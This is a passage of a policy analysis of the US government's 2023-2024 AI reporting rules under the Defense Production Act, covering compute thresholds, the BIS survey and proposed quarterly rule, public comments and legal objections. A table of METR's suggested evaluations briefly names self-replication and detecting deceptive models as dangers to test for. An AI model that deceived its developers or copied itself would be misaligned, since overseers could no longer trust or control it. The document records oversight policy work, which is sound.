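Their other arguments are practical. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing a developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule will usually end up with a weaker model. Most important for the 2023 order, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Tests of a model's abilities and counts of its users may be better guides to risk, but neither is possible before the model exists. A rule that requires companies to report training plans has to use a measure available at the planning stage, and it is hard to think of a better one than compute.

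Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to decide which companies must notify the government and examine their models more closely. They do not claim that compute measures risk accurately, and they would generally base decisions about safeguards on the results of that examination. The 2023 order mostly fits this advice. If it caught a harmless model, the developer would have had to fill in some paperwork. Most of the criticism concerns the opposite error, in which the order missed a dangerous model and the government might have heard nothing about it.

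### The case against

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. At those rates, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take between about 1.7 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^23 three years later, well below the order's reporting threshold of 10^26. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that the advantage of very large models will also shrink, because each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement. If so, limits on total compute may not stop powerful AI from becoming widely available.

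Because of this uncertainty, the researcher Sara Hooker calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks a threshold's limited purpose, and that the link between compute and risk may weaken gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

Some of the change has been abrupt, though. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, in which developers refine a model after its long first run on broad data. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on the first run as on post-training. From around September 2024, new methods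 for training models to reason made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut the compute for the first run roughly tenfold and get the same performance. By that rough estimate, a company could match an older kind of model trained with 10^26 operations using little more than 10^25.

This also undermines Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only the first stage, which they gave partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. That advice was reasonable in May 2024 but became much less so once developers began to expand post-training quickly. The 2023 order did not say whether post-training counted. It also did not say how to count compute when a company uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI is unsure whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute for the larger.

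Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computation each time someone uses it, so that it can reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in one that uses these techniques. A threshold for training compute doesn't count the computation added during use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft relied on the belief that ever larger training runs were the main source of progress.

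These objections are strong against a rule that treats every model below 10^26 as safe, but weaker against using compute to find some of the models worth asking about. Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5 did. *Beyond Training* criticizes thresholds but still considers them a useful way to pick out potentially powerful models at the training stage.

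### A fixed line and a growing number of models

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In April 2025, 2 publicly available models were above 10^26 operations and about 30 were above 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports those counts and forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would pass it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. By then, many models above the threshold would be well behind the frontier, and the government would be collecting reports on them while missing more efficient models below it.

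Outsiders cannot be sure which models crossed the reporting threshold. Companies now publish less about how they train their models, so Epoch AI sometimes has to infer compute from test scores, a method that misses the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 it estimated that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. That September it suggested that OpenAI had spent around $200 million on the model's first training stage, while xAI had spent about $500 million to train Grok 4. Grok 4 is the largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the two companies paid similar prices for compute, GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold. OpenAI knows the actual figure, and a reporting rule would have required it to tell the government.

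The order partly addressed these problems by calling for regular updates to the thresholds, but it is not obvious whether officials should have raised or lowered them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, since models can now reach the same ability with less compute. Cheaper chips and the growing number of models are reasons to raise them, since otherwise smaller companies would have to report and officials would have more to read.

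Kumar and Manning examine a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far. They estimate that it would cover 14 to 16 models each year. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the level in the 2023 order. A company could not tell whether it was covered without knowing the size of its rivals' largest training run, which they may keep secret, so the government would have to collect that figure from the leading developers and announce the threshold itself.

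## The first survey and the proposed quarterly rule, 2024

BIS first collected the reports through a single survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule that would have made companies report every quarter. BIS had to publish the proposed rule and invite comments on it, so its details are public. The government has released almost nothing about the survey answers.

### The survey of January 2024

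The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, according to its later notice in the Federal Register. BIS chose the recipients, so a developer it had overlooked would not have received the survey. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the BIS press release for the September proposal, calls the survey a "pilot survey", although companies were legally required to answer it.

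The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), a trade group, commented on the September proposal, and its complaints about the survey that companies had already seen give some idea of the questions. BIS had evidently asked for scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's general performance. It also seems to have asked about tests for dangerous abilities, the role of outside evaluators, and whether a company would "pause" the development or release of a model.

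SIIA thought some of these questions misjudged how companies work. It argued that outside evaluators help a company understand risks but usually cannot declare a model fit for release. The group also wanted more room for explanation, because companies often put safeguards in a product rather than in the model underneath. A form that covered only the model would miss, for example, a chatbot filter that blocks questions about making pathogens. But a thief who copied the model's weights would get the model without the filter, so BIS had good reason to ask about the model by itself.

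Even the companies' answers about training compute may not have been comparable. SIIA noted that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had agreed on principles for calculating it only after BIS issued the survey. Before then, two companies could have counted the operations in similar training runs differently.

### What the government disclosed about the answers

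In October 2024 the Commerce Department said that companies had reported to it their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The government has never named the companies that answered, said how many there were, or released any of their results. It has not said whether any company refused to answer or whether officials acted on what they read.

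Even the combined findings that BIS usually publishes would have been difficult to release here, because only a few companies were developing frontier models in 2024 and readers could have guessed which one owned the largest cluster or planned the largest training run.

The statement about red-team results is also hard to interpret, because companies may have had few or no finished models above the order's computing threshold to test. In September BIS wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, likewise expected the proposed rule to affect a limited number of organizations, "if any, at present", in its comment *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024).

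The companies may have sent results for existing models below the threshold, since BIS had selected them for what they were developing or planning. They may also have tested early versions of larger models that were still in training. The government has not said which models were tested, so the October statement is weak evidence that officials had seen test results for any model above the threshold. The training plans were probably more useful to officials, since they could cover models that would cross the threshold.

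When it published the proposal, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The lower limit of zero seems odd, since BIS had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier. It can still be consistent with the Commerce Department's announcement the following month that companies had reported clusters capable of training powerful models, because a cluster too small to report could train a very large model over a longer period. BIS may also have avoided using its confidential survey answers in a public document. It cited a public count by Epoch AI for its claim about models in use.

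### The missing testing standard

The 2023 order gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to write guidance on red-team testing. According to *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), NIST's AI Safety Institute released a draft that month called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The institute advised developers to judge a model's risk by evaluating its abilities rather than by its training compute, though it acknowledged that the link between ability and harm can be unclear.

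The institute's guidance on managing risks was still a draft in October, when METR commented on the BIS proposal, and the institute later issued a second draft instead of a final version. The Commerce Department described this guidance and NIST's separate guidance on generative AI as voluntary frameworks. At the end of 2024, therefore, developers had federal advice on managing risks, but no federal standard required them to run the same tests or score the results the same way.

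The draft also created legal uncertainty, because the order's four interim subjects applied only until NIST issued its guidance. METR treated the July draft as that guidance, but a company could have argued that a draft did not count and that the four subjects still applied.

BIS's proposed rule left the question open. Its text required companies to report results from "relevant AI red-team testing", but did not mention NIST or list any subjects. BIS named the four subjects only in its explanation of the rule, while its press release described red-teaming as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company with results from a chemical weapons test could reasonably have wondered whether they counted as relevant. METR suggested adding the NIST reference and the four subjects to the text.

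METR also found a mistake that BIS had copied from the order. Companies were to describe the steps they had taken "to improve performance on these red-team tests". In a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a higher score means the model is more dangerous, so METR proposed replacing "performance" with "safety".

Its comment included a list of tests that BIS could ask about, which gives an idea of what a common standard might have contained:

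| Danger | Some of the evidence METR suggested |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology; studies comparing people who plan a weapon with and without a model's help |
| Cyberattacks | The share of 40 professional-level hacking challenges that the model solves |
| Self-replication and AI research | Performance on self-replication tasks and on machine learning engineering; a staff survey on how fast they expect AI to improve in the next year |
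| Deception | How reliably the company's methods detect a deceptive model |
| Theft of the model | A checklist of security measures, grouped into five levels |

For studies with human participants, METR wanted companies to report how experienced the participants were, how long they had, and whether the developer had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. These details can change what a result means. For example, one company's model may look safer than another's because it was tested with refusals in place, even if it contains as much dangerous information.

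Chaudhry (2024) went further in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asking BIS on behalf of the Future of Life Institute to collect the raw data, the unusual results that testers had set aside, and anonymous profiles of the testers, including any financial ties to the company. One of his reasons was that companies usually report averages. Suppose a model gives workable instructions for a weapon in one of 200 attempts and useless answers in the rest. Its average score will be close to zero, but an official concerned with biological attacks would want to know about the one success. Raw data would have helped BIS only if it had staff who could analyze it, and nothing in the proposal dealt with hiring them.

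### How the quarterly rule would have worked

BIS published the proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and accepted comments until 11 October. In January BIS had decided whom to question. The main change was that any "covered U.S. person" above a threshold would have had to notify BIS without waiting for a survey. That term included American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS specified that universities and research centers could be covered too.

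The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, contrasted the proposal with the companies' voluntary commitments, which let them choose what to share and when. Under the rule, BIS would have chosen the questions, and companies that did not comply could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

A company would have had to notify BIS if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if it acquired or built a large enough computing cluster. The notice could be short, but BIS would then have sent detailed questions on at least four topics. The 2023 order listed three of them: training activities, model weights and red-team results. BIS added the fourth, which was any other information about the models' safety and reliability or about risks to national security, though it presented all four as requirements of the order. The fourth topic was broad enough to cover almost any question about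 a model. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* pointed companies to the list so they could start preparing their answers.

Companies that had fully answered the January survey would not have had to repeat themselves. They would have reported only additions, updates and changes.

### One company's year

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and that an imaginary American developer called Northfield was planning its first model above the threshold. Its year might have gone like this:

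| Date | Event | Deadline or period in the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Northfield emails BIS that it will train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations from June to September | Each notice covers plans for the next six months, in this case to 15 October |
| 22 April | BIS sends its questions | None for BIS |
| 22 May | Northfield's answers are due | 30 days |
| 2 June | BIS tells Northfield that its answer on protecting model weights is incomplete | None for BIS |
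| 16 June | Northfield's corrected answer is due | 14 days |
| 20 June | BIS asks Northfield to clarify who can enter its server rooms | None for BIS |
| 27 June | Northfield's reply is due | 7 days, but Northfield may ask for more time |
| 15 July | Northfield sends its second notice, adding a large cluster that will arrive in September | Covers plans to 15 January 2026 |
| 15 October | Northfield reports that the training run is complete and the cluster has arrived | Covers plans to 15 April 2026 |
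| 15 January 2026 | Northfield affirms that it has nothing to report | First of seven such statements |

BIS could have sent new questions, with the same deadlines, after the July and October notices. If Northfield planned no more large models or clusters, it would have had to send an email saying so every quarter until the seventh email, on 15 July 2027. After that, it could have stopped until it had something new to report.

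With the April notice, BIS would have known about the model at least six weeks before training began and had Northfield's first answers at least ten days before. The rule would have worked less well if Northfield had changed its plans. Suppose that on 20 July, five days after its second notice, the company decided to train another model, and trained it from 1 August to 30 September. Its next notice would not have been due until 15 October. If BIS had sent questions a week later, the answers would have been due on 21 November, 16 weeks after training started and seven weeks after it ended.

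Northfield might not even have had to mention the second model. BIS's explanation of the rule covered activities from the quarter that had just ended as well as plans for the next six months, but the detailed instructions for notices covered only the plans.

The same inconsistency affected red-team results. Suppose Northfield finished testing its first model in December and released it on 10 January 2026. Five days later it would have had no training run or cluster to report, so under the text of the rule it could have sent the short statement that it had nothing to report. BIS would have sent its questions in response to notices of training runs and clusters, and the text set no separate date for submitting a finished model's test results. According to the explanation, however, a company would have had to report any additions to what it had already told BIS, and new test results would surely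 have been an addition. BIS could also have asked for the results in another survey. But this was still a significant gap in the drafting, because the administration had presented the whole requirement as a way to get safety test results.

### Changes to the thresholds

BIS kept the order's main threshold for models but altered the others:

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
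| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Network within a cluster | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of a cluster | A single datacenter | No such condition |

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that the new networking threshold was higher than the order's. By itself, this change would have exempted clusters with slower connections, such as 200 Gbit/s. But BIS also removed the condition that all the machines had to be in one datacenter, which could have brought other clusters in. An owner could no longer have avoided reporting by dividing its chips between two buildings if a fast enough network joined them. BIS did not say whether "data center networking", the term it used, included a long-distance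 link between two cities.

BIS wrote "without sparsity" because some chips can skip certain calculations that involve zeros, which can double their advertised speed. It wanted owners to use the lower figure. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the standard formula for training compute. But BIS still did not say whether owners should use a chip's speed with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the number of chips in a reportable cluster remained uncertain by a factor of about two.

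BIS defined training, a term the order had left open, as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning. It did not explain whether a company had to add together the operations used in different stages. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 4 × 10^25 for later ones, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If each stage was a separate "training run", none would be reportable. Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), complained that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that did not count.

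### The estimated burden

BIS estimated that the reports would take the new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, much more than the 8 to 14 hours an ordinary BIS survey takes a company.

SIIA, CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, all thought the estimate too low. The Chamber said in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that each report would need the staff who run the computers, build the models, carry out the red-team tests and forecast customers' demand, as well as lawyers. None of the three offered its own estimate. The Chamber also called 333 hours the maximum per company, but it is the minimum if the total is right. With only five companies reporting, each would have spent 1,000 hours.

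The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a group that lobbied for AI safety rules, argued instead that the cost was minimal compared with that of developing large models or running large clusters. This seems right even if the trade groups were correct about the hours. If BIS's figure was ten times too low, a company would have needed about 3,300 hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. Training a model with 10^26 operations cost on the order of $100 million, judging by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. The more serious burden may have been on the time of a few senior engineers and testers, whom a company could not easily replace.

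SIIA also worried about start-ups. BIS had already addressed this concern in the proposal, writing that only well-resourced technology companies could afford enough computing power to exceed the thresholds.

### Disagreement over how often to report

BIS chose quarterly notices to get timely information on a schedule that companies could plan for. The trade groups wanted less frequent reporting. The Chamber recommended annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted annual or semi-annual ones. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, and warned that BIS might struggle to review so much material every quarter.

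Semi-annual notices would have been a workable compromise for planned training, because each notice covered plans for the next six months and two would have covered the year. Annual notices would have left out half of each year, and none of the three groups suggested a longer planning period to make up for it. A company could have planned, trained and released a model between two annual reports.

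Several safety organizations thought even quarterly reports could come too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, supported the quarterly schedule but wanted companies to report unexpected plans promptly, for example within a business week. Otherwise, it warned, a company might have an incentive to start a risky training run just after filing a report. It also suggested tying the interval between reports to the usual length of a large training run, so that BIS would ask more often if training became faster.

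Other groups focused on unexpected changes in what a model could do. Chaudhry proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected dangerous abilities. Palisade Research, another safety nonprofit, proposed five days for major improvements that posed an imminent security risk. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended reporting sudden breakthroughs outside the quarterly schedule.

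These proposals would have closed the gap in Northfield's case, where BIS learned of a second model only after training had finished, but they would have been harder to enforce than fixed dates. A deadline for unplanned training runs was the easier reform, because a company knows when it has started a run, while its staff may disagree for weeks about whether a surprising test result is a major improvement or a fault in the test.

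Palisade Research, IAPS and Chaudhry also wanted BIS to hear from employees directly, in case a company's official report was misleading or left out internal disagreement. Palisade Research proposed that BIS interview staff from several teams every quarter. Palisade also wanted companies to forecast when models would acquire particular dangerous abilities, and to summarize each report for readers without technical training.

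### Keeping the reports secure

BIS proposed to receive notices at an ordinary email address. Industry and safety groups both objected. A spy who obtained the reports together would have learned where the largest clusters were, how each company protected its model weights, and which models had dangerous abilities.

SIIA criticized the practice of encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email, since an intruder who got into the mailbox would find both. It recommended a secure web portal like one the government's cybersecurity agency already used. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. METR proposed keeping email but having BIS publish an encryption key, so that companies could send messages that only authorized BIS staff could read. Any of these would have been a fairly inexpensive improvement.

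The trade groups also asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act. BIS already considered survey responses exempt and promised in the proposal to treat the AI reports as confidential under section 705, but CCIA wanted the rule to state the exemption.

Some other commenters worried more that BIS would share too little. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. Technical discoveries that could help a rival build powerful AI, and details of a company's cybersecurity, would get the strictest protection. Officials could share test results with selected agencies, such as the AI Safety Institute, and release general information that posed little risk. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wanted BIS to tell AI companies and open-source developers about software vulnerabilities. This would have helped them fix the flaws, but BIS would have had to avoid disclosing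 a company's confidential report.

### Disagreement over who should report

Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology think tank, argued that BIS should replace the compute threshold with a performance threshold, and pointed out that this would match the approach in NIST's draft. A performance threshold would have suited finished models but not planned ones, which have no performance to measure.

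MIRI and the Center for AI Policy both supported compute thresholds for the time being. MIRI expected that BIS might have to lower the threshold, since it estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Mozilla, by contrast, feared that without regular updates the rule would spread from frontier models to smaller developers, so it asked BIS to review the thresholds every six months. SIIA and CCIA asked for a common method of counting compute, based on the Frontier Model Forum's principles.

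Chaudhry also proposed a national registry of large collections of AI chips, with reports from chipmakers on big sales. MIRI wanted cloud companies to report some customers who stayed below the threshold, because a developer might split its work among several providers to avoid reporting. Both ideas would have given BIS a way to check developers' reports, but they would also have extended the rule to many more companies and transactions.

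Mozilla and Omaar raised the problem of open-source projects, which may have contributors in many countries and no clear owner. Mozilla gave the example of an American who contributes to a project in their spare time and has no control over its plans. It was unclear from the proposed text whether that person would have to notify BIS if the project crossed the threshold, and the definition of a company included "any other organized group of persons". Few volunteer projects could have paid for a training run of that size, and a company that releases its model openly, as Meta does, would clearly still have to report. But BIS could have removed the doubt by stating that whoever carried out the training run had to report it.

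Mozilla also asked when an idea for a model becomes a plan that a company must report. A start-up might sketch a huge model long before it has the money to build it, and BIS presumably did not want a notice every time. A clear test, such as whether the company had reserved the computing power, would have helped companies and reduced pointless notices.

Most of these organizations wanted BIS to amend the rule, but Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for limited government, wanted BIS to withdraw it. The foundation argued that the rule would burden developers, threaten their trade secrets and misuse the Act. An agency normally answers such comments when it issues a final rule. BIS had not issued one when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so the commenters never received a formal reply.

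## The dispute over whether the Act allows such reports

No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act allowed the AI reports. From early 2024, Republican officials disputed that it did, but BIS did not publish its full legal argument until the proposed rule of September 2024, more than seven months after it sent companies the compulsory survey.

### The government's argument

BIS started from the Act's general purpose of ensuring that American industry can supply what the national defense needs. In the Federal Register, it argued that those needs now include AI. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models to make their equipment more accurate, makers of satellites and radar used them to clean up signals, and security companies used them to detect cyberattacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve all these products further. Other countries were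 building such models into their defenses, so American manufacturers would have to build them into their products to stay competitive, and the Act treats competitiveness as part of industry's ability to support the national defense.

From this, BIS worked out what the government needed to know:

| Premise | Information needed | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| The models must be available to defense manufacturers | How many US companies are developing them, plan to, or have the hardware to do so | Whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model |
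| They must be reliable, because an accident could kill someone | How companies train models to respond to different inputs, and how they test them | How far defense manufacturers can use a given model |
| They must be secure, because an enemy could disable or manipulate them | Companies' cybersecurity measures, staff and practices | Which models are safe to build into defense products |
| Hostile states or terrorists may use them against the United States | Dangerous abilities, including red-team results | Whether to invest in countermeasures or in safeguards against theft and misuse |

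The last step relied on section 705, which lets the president collect information to administer the Act, including for studies of whether industry can support the national defense. If the earlier steps are correct, the AI reports are part of such a study.

BIS's evidence was weakest on the need for large general-purpose models. Its examples of AI in defense were mostly specialized systems, such as software that flies a jet drone, and these probably fell well outside the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. For the larger models, BIS could only forecast that manufacturers would need them. Later events supported that forecast, since by 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model enough to threaten the company with the Act.

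### Production or supervision

Most critics argued that the Act is meant to get things made, but that Biden was using it to supervise the companies that make them. Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, made this case in a February 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Raimondo. All twenty were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Republican AGs Express Concern over Potential for Political Bias*. In their view, according to a statement from the Utah Attorney General, the president may order the production of materials for military defense, but the Act gives him no power to supervise the development of a new technology.

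Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired a House technology subcommittee, cited the letter at a hearing that March and called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". The transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), records a fuller argument from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology. Chilson argued that nothing threatened the supply of AI because the United States led the world in it, and that reports would not increase production even if something did. He added that the president could not use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order told companies to produce, Chilson answered that they had to produce documents full of sensitive information.

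Section 705 does not depend on a shortage, so Chilson's points about supply are weaker here than they would have been against an order to expand production. The government can hardly be expected to prove a shortage before it may ask for information, and a study that found the AI industry healthy would still be a study of its capabilities. Even Omaar, who opposed the compute threshold, agreed that the data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

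Burchett also asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production. Neither Chilson nor Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, knew of an earlier case. But BIS had done this for decades through its industrial base surveys. It had assessed the AI industry in 1994, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), a defense of the rule's legality from the Institute for Law & AI.

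Mace and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, objected that the country was not at war. When Obernolte raised this with Raimondo in June 2024, she replied that defense today means AI, chips, data centers, satellites and drones as well as tanks and missiles. The exchange appears in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Raimondo explained why AI matters to defense, but not why her department needed red-team results. She could have pointed out that the Act expressly covers defense needs in peacetime.

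Ashley Mehra raised a more careful version of the objection in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a paper published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra, a law student and Mercatus fellow, accepted that section 705 is broad enough to give the president significant discretion over reporting. But she stressed that the information must serve the administration of the Act, and she thought Biden's real concerns were ethics, transparency and bias.

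Her legal test seems right, but her evidence is weak. The aims she quotes, such as labeling AI content and preventing discrimination, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. The reporting provisions in section 4.2 dealt with security, and their interim list of test topics did not include bias. BIS had published its defense-related reasons four months before her paper.

Some of the administration's own statements were less helpful to its case. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the proposed rule, described it as a system "to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. That sounds more like monitoring a technology than checking whether the defense industry can get enough of it.

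### How far "national defense" stretches

Bioterrorism and cyberattacks fit fairly easily within the Act's definition of national defense. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Letter for the Record* (2024) argues that this broad definition leaves the Act open to abuse. The risk of abuse is a reason for Congress to narrow the definition, but it is not evidence that Biden exceeded it.

Mehra tried to find a limit in the Act's existing text. In her view, a problem in one industry counts only if it has wider consequences for national defense. She thought Trump broke this rule when he used the Act to keep meat plants open during the pandemic, and Biden broke it when he used the Act to speed up baby formula production, since shoppers could buy other food or other brands. She considered vaccines a proper use because they had no substitute.

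Bullock draws the opposite lesson from the Act's history. Presidents of both parties have used it for decades for purposes far from weapons production, including to supply California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to stop Chinese companies from buying stakes in American chip firms. Congress kept renewing the Act throughout and widened its definition of "national defense" several times. This makes a narrow reading harder to defend, although past practice does not prove that a use is lawful.

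Mehra's approach also supports the AI reports more than she suggests. She wanted any new order to be concretely connected to defense capabilities, address specific threats, and meet tangible defense needs. She thought a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities under those conditions, and could even require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter cyberattacks. Requiring evaluations and training would have been more intrusive than the 2023 order, which did not make companies run tests.

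A report on a model's ability to find software flaws could probably have met all three conditions. A report on whether a model could copy itself would have been less likely to meet them, because in 2024 that threat was still largely hypothetical.

### A survey with no end date

Earlier industrial base surveys usually ended in a single assessment of an industry. The proposed rule had no end date. Bullock, who thought the rule lawful, acknowledged that this was new, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation made it one of its main objections. The objection applied much less to the January 2024 survey, which BIS sent only once.

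When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. In 2021 James Baker, a former federal judge, examined the Act's possible uses for AI in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Bullock quotes Baker's prediction that using section 705 on AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy", but also his view that the section is clearly written and grants strong authority.

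The text mostly supports Baker, since regulations and record-keeping usually involve continuing duties. The 2003 amendment also says that the power "includes" industry studies, so the power is not limited to them. Still, if a court had decided that an endless series of reports was not a study, BIS would have had to show that the reports helped to administer the Act in some other way.

BIS made its position harder to defend by treating the reports as both routine and special. It planned to collect them under its existing paperwork clearance, which covers surveys on subjects such as employment, finances and production, sometimes with "a few non-standard questions". But it gave the AI reports their own section of the regulations and reserved the right to ask about topics not on its list. A company could have argued that an inquiry with no end date and no fixed list of questions lacked the defined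 scope that section 705 requires.

In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the trade group SIIA asked BIS to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to its national defense concerns, which would have reduced this risk.

### The major questions doctrine

Courts normally decide what an agency may do by reading the statute. Under the major questions doctrine, they also require clear authorization from Congress, not just general wording, when an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance, especially one it has not used before. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it could push electricity generation away from coal.

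Mehra thought a court might apply the doctrine to the AI reports because compliance could be expensive and delay products. She also pointed to the political interest in AI. State legislators had introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, and 80 had become law, while Congress had yet to settle the issue.

The cost argument is weak. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry comes to $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. The rule also didn't include a waiting period that would have delayed a release.

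Chilson argued more persuasively that Biden's use of the Act had no limiting principle. Mace asked the witnesses whether the government could use the same reasoning to demand secret plans from companies in any emerging field, and Chilson and Thierer thought it could. Most of BIS's argument would also apply to quantum computers or advanced batteries. But Congress had given the president a general power to study industries, and BIS had already used it on a wide range of them. Only the standing duty to report and the questions about misuse were new.

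Some defenders of the order made a much weaker argument, based on Congress's failure to act. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the president had to act because Congress would not, and complained that half of the 31 laws it had passed that session named post offices. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the only witness chosen by the Democrats, also said that the administration had turned to the Act in the absence of legislation. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, replied that a slow Congress does not give the president the right to legislate. Timmons was right, and Connolly's argument could have helped the challengers in a major questions case, because it implies that Congress had not yet granted the power.

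The doctrine's reach is still uncertain. Mehra noted that courts had traditionally applied it to agency regulations, so it might not apply to an executive order, but BIS's rule would have been an agency regulation. She also thought courts would defer more to a president acting on foreign threats. That argument is now somewhat weaker because, as LawAI noted in 2026, the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

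An article from NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, describes a hypothetical in which large defense contractors sue over a mobilization under the Act and have a strong case under the doctrine. A court would probably be less suspicious of a demand for information than of an order to change what a factory makes.

### The end of deference to agencies

For forty years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even when the judges would have read it differently. Lawyers called this *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court overruled it on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the New Lines Institute (2024), a think tank, called monumental for administrative law. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) reports that courts cited the decision as many as 810 times within a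 year.

The decision came five months after the AI survey and less than three months before the proposed rule. If the dispute had reached a court, the judges would have decided for themselves what counts as an industry study, and would no longer have had to accept BIS's view just because it was reasonable.

But under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an official discretion, and a court then checks that the official has stayed within the limits Congress set. Section 705 gives the president discretion to decide what information is "necessary or appropriate." A court would therefore have had good reason to let BIS choose the individual questions, while deciding for itself whether the reports served the Act.

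### Free speech and trade secrets

The attorneys general feared that officials would use the reports to influence what AI models say. According to Fox News, they called the requirement a "pretext" for identifying AI developers and pressuring them. At the March hearing, Thierer warned of "jawboning", or informal pressure by officials who lack the legal power to give an order. Chilson worried that people would avoid using AI tools to say things the government might dislike.

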